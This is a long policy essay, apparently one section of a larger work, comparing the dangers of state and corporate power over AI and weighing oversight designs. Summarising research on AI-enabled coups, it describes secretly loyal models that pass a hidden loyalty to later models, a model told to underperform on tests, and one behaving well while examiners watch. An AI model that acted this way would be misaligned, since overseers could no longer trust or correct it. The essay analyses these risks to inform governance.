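Libertarians say that a weak agency has nothing worth capturing, and their critics say that it is easier for industry to pressure. Both are partly right, because they describe different kinds of capture. An agency needs power to grant an industry favours, but an industry that wants to be left alone needs only an agency that cannot find out what it is doing.

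In a 1991 model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a legislature relies on an agency to discover facts about a firm, and the firm gains if the agency hides what it has learned. An agency that never learns anything has nothing to hide, so the firm has no reason to bribe it. This supports the libertarians only in a narrow sense, because the firm then keeps its secret without paying a bribe.

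The airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board despite its capable staff, because it could keep out their rivals. But the board's experts also helped end the arrangement. In 1975, two years before Kahn became chairman, a special staff report recommended that the government give up most of its control over fares and entry.

Boeing's view of the 737 MAX prevailed at the FAA without any need for bribery, because the agency had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. About 45 FAA officials oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf. After two of the planes crashed, an international review panel found that the agency did not adequately understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

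These cases suggest that expertise does not prevent capture, but that a lack of expertise makes one kind of capture almost automatic. A government with strong powers and few experts would be most exposed, because companies would have something to gain from its decisions and officials would have to rely on the companies for the facts.

The United States is uncomfortably close to that. Semafor reports that after the June executive order, officials told CAISI to stop its similar work while they set up the new review process. Within days of the order, Lutnick used his export powers against Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Amazon sells its own AI models, though nothing suggests it meant to harm Anthropic. But a less scrupulous company could learn from the episode that the quickest way to stop a rival's model is to show the government a frightening demonstration that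 nobody there has time to check.

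## Which concentration of power is worse?

Libertarians and their critics could agree on every fact about the Fable 5 order and the Hugging Face attack and still disagree about whom to fear more. This disagreement is much older than AI, and some of the most useful vocabulary for it comes from Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who revived a Roman idea of liberty in *Republicanism* (1997).

### Two kinds of domination

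Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as independence from arbitrary power. His standard example is a slave whose kind master, in practice, never interferes with his life. Pettit says the slave is still unfree, because the master could start interfering tomorrow without asking anyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Romans distinguished domination by private parties (*dominium*) from domination by the state (*imperium*). Philip Pettit fears both. He wants a state strong enough to protect people from private masters, but only if citizens can control and contest what it does. A law they control in this way restricts them without dominating them.

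On this view, a developer can dominate people while behaving well. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but the public could not have required it to. By the same standard, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also counts as domination, because it gave no criteria and allowed no appeal.

Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere is freer than the slave of a cruel master. The choice between these views affects AI policy. If unchecked power is wrong in itself, every frontier developer needs a check, however good its record, but if the problem is the likelihood of abuse, someone has to estimate that likelihood.

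In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue for a strong state and a strong society because of much the same two dangers. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan" is one strong enough to crush its society. They argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between them.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and predict what everyone does, or it could spread so widely that private groups overwhelm the government. They also cite research suggesting that industrial jobs helped democracy, because factory workers could organise in large numbers and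 were hard to suppress. If AI did most of the work, citizens would lose that source of strength against both governments and companies.

The absent state that Bullock and colleagues describe results from AI spreading to many people, which is closer to what decentralists hope for than to what critics of the big developers fear. Their framework doesn't clearly account for a single company strong enough to rule. Such a company would formally belong to society, which is supposed to restrain the state, but it would restrain the state for its own benefit.

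### A company that governed

The English East India Company was a private business that came to hold powers of government. It received its royal charter in 1600 and spent its first century and a half mainly on trade. In 1757 its private army defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose own state was falling apart, gave the company the right to collect land taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. More than 20 million people then paid taxes to a business whose shareholders lived mostly in Britain. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed millions, by some estimates as many as ten million. The company kept collecting taxes, and its governor, Warren Hastings, reported in 1772 that revenue in 1771 had exceeded that of 1768, before the famine.

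Parliament knew little about what the East India Company did in India and had some reason not to ask, because many members owned shares and the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767. Parliament intervened in 1773, when the company was running out of money and needed a loan of £1.4 million. The Regulating Act of 1773 made the company's directors show ministers their correspondence about government, war and revenue. In 1784 Parliament added a Board of Control to supervise the directors. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a large rebellion and 93 years after the company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

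Critics of withholding oversight can say that the East India Company gained an army and a tax base because the local state was too weak to stop it and Britain did not supervise it. Libertarians can say that a state gave the company its monopoly, and that Indians were no better able to remove the Crown than the company. Around three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under the Crown's rule. In Pettit's terms, Britain replaced private domination (dominium) with domination by the state (imperium) in 1858, and Indians stayed dominated until independence in 1947. The case is therefore stronger evidence against rulers whom the ruled cannot remove than against companies as such.

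Today's developers have no armies, and they operate under functioning governments. But in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes how companies could again come to share a state's powers. Governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear their rivals. The companies then buy up much of the economy, and security fears draw them into the national security apparatus. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case. He thinks colonialism is its closest precedent, mainly because of what colonialism did to the cultures of the colonised.

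### AI-enabled coups

Dictators need soldiers, as the East India Company did. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if rulers no longer needed them. They consider three groups who might use AI to seize a country: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Buterin also worried about rulers who no longer need helpers, but Davidson and colleagues work out the steps by which such a takeover could happen.

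"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. The first is "singular loyalties", where AI systems openly obey one leader. A head of state could justify demanding this of military robots by pointing to his role as commander-in-chief. The second is "secret loyalties", where AI systems appear to serve an institution but work for somebody else. A chief executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until an army bought a system that contained it. The third is "exclusive access", where only a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion or political strategy.

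These factors reinforce one another. For instance, exclusive access would help a leader hide a secret loyalty because outside auditors would have only weaker AI to search for it.

A plotter could seize power while controlling only part of an army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. Coups tend to succeed when everyone else believes they have already succeeded. Davidson later told an interviewer that having 10 per cent of military AI systems secretly loyal to a plotter could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

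Davidson and colleagues do not rank heads of state against company leaders. They say that leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties, while their examples of open loyalty in armies and governments mostly involve heads of state. In *46*, an episode of his podcast on AI risk, Filan (2025) asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He got there by imagining two uncertain steps, each about 40 per cent likely, which multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because the risks of a company coup and an executive coup add up. He thought that China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup, since their leaders had already removed most of the limits on their power.

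The head of state's route looks easier, because he already has legal command of the armed forces. He mainly needs the law to leave open whom military AI must obey. A chief executive has to secretly make an AI loyal to him, get it into weapons that other firms build, and trust that its loyalty is real. Davidson acknowledged these obstacles to Filan. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors and security staff, who already worry about Chinese spies, would be looking for flaws. He also agreed with Filan that company leaders who fear losing control of their own AI might hesitate to use it for a plot. However, fewer people watch a chief executive than watch a president.

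All of this assumes AI well beyond today's, and the scenarios are invented. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In a 2026 essay on whether a company could overpower nations, Cotra gives the company route more weight, treating a short lead as potentially decisive. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic later tested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues had called particularly promising, which was to use contracts between companies and governments to restrict how officials use AI. They favored contracts partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon avoided Anthropic's terms by signing with OpenAI, but OpenAI's contract kept some limits, so the remedy did not fail completely.

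Although Davidson and colleagues fear heads of state, they want more public oversight of frontier projects, with technical staff working for the legislature as well as the executive. The American arrangement falls well short of that, because the experts work for the executive and several are moving closer to the president.

### State and company compared

The table compares the two kinds of power on particular points, based on these cases. Its judgements are for a democracy such as the United States in late 2026.

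| Criterion | Which is worse today | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | The state, by far | Armed forces that depend on one developer's AI |
| Ability to leave | The state | One developer far ahead of the others |
| Ability to remove the leaders | The company | A government that rigs elections or ignores them |
| Secrecy | The company, narrowly | More classified government use of AI |
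| Speed | The company | Heavier use of emergency powers |
| Reversibility | The state | AI that replaces the people a ruler depends on |
| Reach | The company | A powerful government that controls its developers |

Governments are usually more dangerous than companies in their use of force. In the twentieth century the governments of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China caused tens of millions of deaths. A chief executive who wanted to jail a critic would have to persuade a prosecutor and then a court. The comparison changes in countries whose governments cannot keep order, where a militia may be a greater danger than any official. It would also change if an army relied on software that one company could secretly control.

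It is easier to leave an AI company than a country, because a customer can cancel a subscription in a minute but an emigrant needs another country to accept them. The United Nations estimated that only 3.7 per cent of the world's people lived outside the country of their birth in 2024. But being able to cancel doesn't help people who were never customers, and leaving gets harder as AI becomes part of more kinds of work. Carvalho warns that the leading companies could come to "control a large part of the world's cognitive labor force" and could hurt a disfavoured firm, or a whole country, by cutting off access. He says this depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up, and at present several companies are closely matched.

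**Ability to remove the leaders.** American voters took both houses of Congress from the president's party in November, and the Constitution bars him from winning a third term. Voters have no comparable way to remove Mark Zuckerberg as head of Meta. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of essays that present AGI as the next stage of history, makes the broader complaint that the people whose futures AGI will shape most have no part in deciding which risks are acceptable.

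In an autocracy, concentrating power in the government is worse than leaving it with private developers. Chinese officials can rein in a company's founder, as they did with Jack Ma of Alibaba after he criticised financial regulators in 2020, but nobody outside the Communist Party can remove those officials. Democracies can also become autocracies. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A head of state who replaced civil servants with loyal AI might face less resistance in making the same change.

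**Secrecy.** Governments can classify what they do and prosecute people who reveal it, as the United States has sought to do with Snowden. But American officials face freedom-of-information requests, inspectors general and congressional committees, which have no equivalent inside a private company. A developer can keep a model secret, and legislators would have to suspect the model exists before they could subpoena the company about it. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Government secrecy could become the worse problem if governments used much more AI in classified work, where the public learns little and judges tend to defer to the government.

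Companies can usually act faster than governments, because officials have to work through budgets, consultations and courts and a chief executive does not, though the Commerce Department did take Fable 5 offline within hours. Faster AI progress would widen this difference, since a lead of a few months could then become a lead of many doublings. Davidson has estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates, which is about the distance between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If he is even roughly right, a company could become far more powerful between two sessions of Congress.

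Companies lose power quite easily, while authoritarian governments can keep it for decades. Nokia sold around four in ten of the world's mobile phones in 2008 and had sold its phone business by 2014. The Soviet state lasted 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s. The East India Company also held on for generations, but it did so by becoming a government. Davidson and colleagues think AI could let a coup leader stay in power indefinitely, since AI systems could keep pursuing his goals and he would need no human allies who might turn on him. Nobody can test that claim now, but if it is true, it applies equally to a president and to a chief executive who has taken a president's place.

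Most governments rule only their own territory, while a developer can serve or harm people almost anywhere. An Australian whose health records an American company's agents might have opened has less influence over that company than over her own government, because neither she nor her parliament controls it. The US government can also affect people abroad, as it did in June when its order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 as well as Americans. In his interview with Filan, Davidson argued that foreigners benefit when power inside the United States is divided, because American companies then compete to sell them AI cheaply and some American factions want to treat allies well. A single ruler in control of every developer could charge the rest of the world whatever he liked.

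The state is worse on three of these criteria and the company on four, but the count means little because the criteria do not matter equally. Force matters most, because a ruler with enough of it can close the borders, cancel elections and silence the press, which would make him worse on almost every other criterion too. Libertarians are therefore right that the worst states are more dangerous than the worst companies, as long as the companies do not acquire the force of a state.

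### What the public thinks

In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The three-point difference is weak evidence of whom people fear more, especially as one question concerned good conduct and the other competence. Trust in business may be improving. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025.

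Trust in government depends heavily on who is in office. In the spring of 2024, under President Biden, 35 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans told Pew that they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. By September 2025, under President Trump, the figures were 9 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans, and overall trust had fallen to 17 per cent. Each party's supporters seem to fear the government mostly when the other party runs it, which illustrates the successor problem.

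Yet after the November elections Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. A Gallup survey in spring 2025 had found the same share. According to Wiblin, 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

A person can consistently distrust the government and still want it to restrain companies, as someone might distrust the local police and still call them about a burglary. But supporting "safety rules" in a poll requires no tradeoffs, and the question does not mention a new agency or who would control it. Libertarians can fairly say that the polls do not show support for licensing, but it would be harder for them to claim that the public shares their view that the state is the greater danger from AI.

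Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about nine in ten Indians trusted their own government to do so effectively, compared with about one in five Greeks.

### A break-even rule

Even someone who is sure that state abuse would be worse than company abuse has not yet answered the question about state capacity. The choice is between building some capacity and withholding it, and neither option removes the state or the developers. What matters is how much the choice changes each risk. A simple rule follows, which is only an illustration:

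Building government oversight capacity is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm by making serious company abuse less likely than it adds by making serious state abuse more likely.

Suppose an oversight body would cut the chance of serious company abuse by 4 percentage points over the next twenty years and raise the chance of serious state abuse by 1 point. It would then increase expected harm only if state abuse were more than four times as harmful as company abuse. The table shows the calculation for a country where the chance of company abuse falls from 10 to 6 per cent and the chance of state abuse rises from 20 to 21 per cent, with the harm of company abuse set at 100 in arbitrary units.

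| Harm of state abuse | Expected harm without the body | Expected harm with it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70 | 69 | Build |
| 400 | 90 | 90 | Neither |
| 500 | 110 | 111 | Withhold |

In the first row, state abuse is twice as likely as company abuse and three times as harmful, yet building the body is still slightly better because the rule counts only changes in risk. If the chance of state abuse rose from 2 to 3 per cent instead, every total would be much lower, but the difference between building and withholding would be the same. Fear of the state is therefore a reason to withhold capacity only if that capacity would make the state more dangerous than it already is.

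A libertarian can dispute each number. They might argue that a body with licensing powers would raise the chance of state abuse by 4 points rather than 1, in which case withholding oversight would be better as long as state abuse was more harmful than company abuse. Or they might argue that state abuse could be a thousand times worse than company abuse, if the first means dictatorship and the second means stolen medical records. Then no possible fall in the chance of company abuse would justify a one-point rise in the chance of state abuse.

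Critics of withholding can answer that "serious company abuse" has to include the worst things a developer might do. If a chief executive used secretly loyal AI to take over a government, the harm would be roughly the same as if a president had done it. For those two cases, all that matters is how much withholding changes the probability of each. So the two sides may disagree less about how bad tyranny is than about whether a company could ever impose it, which depends largely on how fast AI improves.

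They also disagree about whether capacity has to raise the risk from the state. Capacity that came with a duty to consult experts and publish reasons might lower that risk, by making orders like the one against Fable 5 harder to issue on weak evidence. Both terms would then favour building capacity, whatever the size of the harms. If the same experts reported only to the president, he could use what they learned against companies that displeased him, and the risk could rise by much more than a point.

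The rule has limits that no choice of numbers would fix. It treats the two abuses as separate, although a government and its favoured developers might commit one together. It counts only power that someone misuses, so it leaves out Pettit's kind master. Nobody can measure a one-percentage-point change in the chance of an event that has never happened, and Davidson calls his own estimate of the whole risk "very made up". People can judge more confidently whether a particular design for an oversight body would raise or lower each risk, because they can inspect features such as whom the body reports to, what it can compel and whether it publishes its findings.

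## Are there arrangements that give neither side control?

Many designs fall between a licensing office and no office, and most of them divide power over AI among several parties. Some give officials information but no way to stop a model, and some let officials stop one only through a fixed procedure. Others leave the checking to private organisations or put the same limits on companies and governments. The designs also differ in who holds power besides the state and how they are likely to fail.

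### Disclosure without a veto

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information but give officials no say over releases. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds for computing and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits.

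California officials cannot order a developer to change a reckless safety plan. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own plan, fails to publish or report required information, or makes a false statement. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

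The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Developers keep most of the power under these laws because they write the plans. Journalists, researchers and rivals can embarrass a company that publishes a bad plan, but a vague one is hard to criticise and almost impossible to violate. Outside audits help only if the auditor can judge a company by a standard the company did not write.

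State laws are also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them by statute. Libertarians have some reason to defend the states, since one faction would find fifty legislatures harder to control than a single federal agency.

### Private verifiers

A private verifier is a non-government organisation that checks developers against a standard, usually under a government licence. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a bargain in which developers accept such checks in return for protection from some lawsuits. It would work like this:

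1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private verifiers. They have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. A developer decides whether to join. If it does, it chooses a verifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer against them once a year.
3. Nobody can then sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
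4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the verifier revokes it because the developer has not met the standards.
5. The commission audits the verifiers and renews their licences. If it finds that a verifier has ignored violations, it can revoke the licence, and every developer that the verifier certified loses its protection.

Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to dealing with misuse of a technology as general as AI. If someone uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He cites estimates that about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 per cent in the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. The protection he proposes would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over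 the July attack.

Under Ball's proposal, the state would learn little directly and could not forbid developers anything. To prevent mission creep, he denies the commission broad power to make rules. The verifiers would hold most of the new power, and he wants several of them so that they compete on cost and method.

The bargain is meant to replace tort law, but it attracts developers only if they fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over misuse. The protection is then worth about $100 million a year, and the developer should accept any audit that costs less. If courts usually reject such claims, the protection is worth very little and a careless developer will stay out. The protection also affects victims' claims. If a thief uses a certified model to steal a patient's medical records, the patient loses the chance to recover money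 from the developer. By contrast, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under Amodei's plan, companies would remain liable even if they obeyed the new safety rules.

One of Ball's main sources is a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, governments set required results, such as an acceptable accident rate, and private regulators compete over how to achieve them. Developers must choose a regulator, though they can switch. This requirement would cover the careless developer who stays out of Ball's scheme, but a libertarian could fairly call it a form of licensing, since a developer that every regulator rejected would have to stop.

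Both versions risk a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient verifier. Ball's remedy is the collective penalty in the last step, which gives each developer a reason to avoid a verifier with a poor reputation. But the penalty is hard to use if one verifier certifies most of the industry. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, only four large audit firms remained. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution, partly because an indictment might have destroyed the firm. A commission with three or four verifiers could face the same problem.

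### What happened when the FAA delegated

The 737 MAX is a test of delegated checking because the FAA left much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. Boeing gave the plane software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. An early safety assessment assumed that the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many of the responsible FAA engineers did not know. Two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators for a House committee later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the certification employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

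Ball's verifiers would not be the developer's employees, which removes the most direct kind of pressure, but they would still depend on developers for business. Ball admits that some of their staff would come from the AI industry and might own shares in the companies they check. He suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, or capping the proportion of staff from the industry.

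The FAA's ignorance is the harder problem. Ball expects a specialised verifier to understand a developer better than an ordinary agency could, and he may be right. But his commission would oversee the verifiers, which would leave it further from the models than they are. Unless it employed people who could repeat some of the verifiers' tests, it would have to judge the verifiers by their paperwork.

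Delegation also worked well for a long time. American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. But aviation's delegates could apply standards agreed over decades, and AI has few agreed standards.

California has begun to build the public side of such a system. SB 813, enacted in 2026, gives the state a way to recognise private organisations that verify AI. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with the state and lets people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolling auditors is much easier than judging their work, and the results will depend on whom the state hires to judge it.

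### A veto with a procedure

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the government itself should be able to stop a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would tie the industry's pace to its progress on safety.

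Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's passage on the veto. The government could block commercial releases, internal training and internal use if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but it would have to follow a defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei was presumably thinking of the order that took his company's Fable 5 offline in June.

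The speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The waiting period does not limit how much a model improves in each round.

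The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made their own proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three proposals by the existing bodies they resemble.

| | Amodei | Demis Hassabis | Sam Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The FAA | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Who decides | A federal agency | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees | A US-led international forum |
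| What it could block | Dangerous models, from the first day | Nothing at first; later perhaps access to the market | Access to frontier models and markets for those it has not certified |

Hassabis's version might come to resemble FINRA, which American stockbrokers have to join and fund. FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that can shut a company out of its market needs a public body to oversee it, and that public body has to understand the dispute.

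The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites, but it cannot force a government to let its inspectors stay. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Altman's forum could apply more pressure by denying outsiders the best American models, but that threat is weak while Chinese companies publish models that trail the leaders by only a few months.

None of the three proposals includes much detail on how a veto would work in practice. American merger law provides one example. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. To block it, they have to persuade a judge. Officials review about 2,000 deals a year and challenge only a small share. The same rule for frontier models would put the burden of proof on the state and prevent it from blocking a model by inaction.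 A dangerous model could do harm in the weeks a judge might need to decide, so officials would also need an emergency power that lapsed unless a court renewed it.

### Objections from both directions

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, attacked these plans in August. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the FINRA-style body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He thinks the "self-regulating" body would really be a government agency that approves models before release, and he predicts long delays, "pure regulatory capture" and a Chinese victory.

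Google released four frontier models in the five weeks to 18 November. An agency with one testing team that spent 30 days on each would have needed four months for those four alone, so the queue Sacks warns about is a real danger. But it would come from having too few testers, and a rule letting developers release a model if the agency hadn't responded by a deadline would prevent it.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises a deeper objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI with human values but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. This is the successor problem again, and a procedure solves only part of it. Judges can reject an order that has no evidence behind it, but they would find it hard to correct an agency that shelved its evidence against a favoured company.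 Making the agency an independent commission might not help much, since President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of two such bodies in 2025.

Common Dreams (2026) cites several other critics who think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". That is a fair reading of the waiting period, but less fair to the principle on pace, which could slow everyone if Congress backed it with substantive requirements. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likes the plan but points to a draft bill from October that Anthropic supported. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Officials could rarely prove that about a model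 a company was still using only internally, so such a condition would make the veto almost useless.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that regulators cannot reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous, so a case-by-case veto would give risky models official approval. Hayek's followers would agree that regulators lack this ability, but would conclude that officials who cannot recognise danger should not be stopping anything. Whether Amodei's middle position works depends on the quality of the tests, which is more a scientific question than a political one.

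Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes harm more likely, but asks whether an industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei now says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, so their views are closer than Karpf's subtitle, "Not Dario Amodei", suggests.

### Examiners inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and he says the work has begun. An evaluator with this access could see internal models and unreported accidents, whereas disclosure laws rely on what the developer reports.

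Banking is the usual model, because American supervisors assign examiners permanently to the largest banks. Their record is mixed. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to Goldman Sachs, said it fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this. She had secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to press Goldman. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, so they knew about many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time.

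Evaluators need someone to report to, and each choice has a drawback. If they report only to the company, it can suppress what they find. According to Freedom Bunker, METR studied in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If evaluators report only to the White House, officials gain inside knowledge of a company they may want to punish. Reporting to several bodies at once, such as a regulator, a congressional committee and the public, makes it harder for any of them to bury a finding.

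The same idea could apply to a government's own use of AI, which the company supplying the AI often cannot see. American departments have inspectors general, who can examine classified work and report to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

### Models that obey the law instead of an owner

Military law already expects soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should similarly build AI agents to refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. They worry especially about governments, whose AI "henchmen" might otherwise commit crimes that human officials would refuse to commit.

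A model that refuses to break the law constrains a president and a chief executive in the same way. Its limits are also easier to defend than Anthropic's contract terms, because elected legislators write them rather than a private company. Military officials would find it hard to object to a model that refuses to commit crimes for them.

A model that obeys the law will do whatever the law allows, including the profiling from purchased location records that Anthropic refused to help with. In an autocracy, the law may be whatever the ruler wants. Even in a democracy, somebody has to decide what an unclear statute means, and if a president's lawyers could change the model's reading of the law, the model would obey the president. A model could instead refuse only the clearest crimes and ask for a court order in doubtful cases, which would prevent a massacre but probably not a slow loss of rights.

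The state, or someone it trusts, would also have to check that the model had this disposition. A model with a secret loyalty would obey the law until breaking it served that loyalty, so it could behave well while examiners were watching. This makes the check harder than testing for a dangerous skill, which a model can demonstrate. No method is known to be reliable. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove the limit, so the rule would mostly restrain armies, agencies and large companies.

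### Equal outside access

Some of the worst scenarios, including the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, depend on a small group having AI that nobody else can use. An equal-access rule would target that advantage. Once a developer used a new model for its own research, it would have to let vetted outsiders use it too, perhaps including rival companies, security firms, courts and legislative staff.

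The government would need to know only that a model existed and who could use it, and would not need to forbid anything. A useful precedent is the 1956 settlement of a federal antitrust case, in which AT&T agreed to license its almost 8,000 existing patents free of charge to other American firms. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that the licences increased innovation by other companies, mostly outside the telephone business.

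Unlike a transistor patent, a powerful AI model could be used to break into a hospital's computers. Each additional organisation with access to such a model also gives spies another place to steal or copy it, and people outside Project Glasswing reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview despite Anthropic's vetting. Equal access would also help rivals catch up and might speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. As a compromise, outsiders could use a model on the developer's computers without receiving its weights. Courts and auditors could then compare what insiders have with what everyone else has, but the developer could still cut off outsiders' access.

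### A public developer

A government could also build AI itself. *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues for a federal programme to develop models that anyone can reuse. Small businesses and charities could build on them without depending on a few companies. Schneier and Sanders concede that a public developer might be slower and its models worse, but they think wider access would be worth it. They reject the cheaper option of buying models from companies because the public would not control how those models were trained.

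By one estimate, training a competitive model cost more than $100 million, already ten times CAISI's yearly appropriation, and costs have risen since. On a smaller budget, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to anyone. It is useful for research and for Swiss languages, but it did not compete with the leading commercial models. SB 53 takes a modest step in this direction by creating a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

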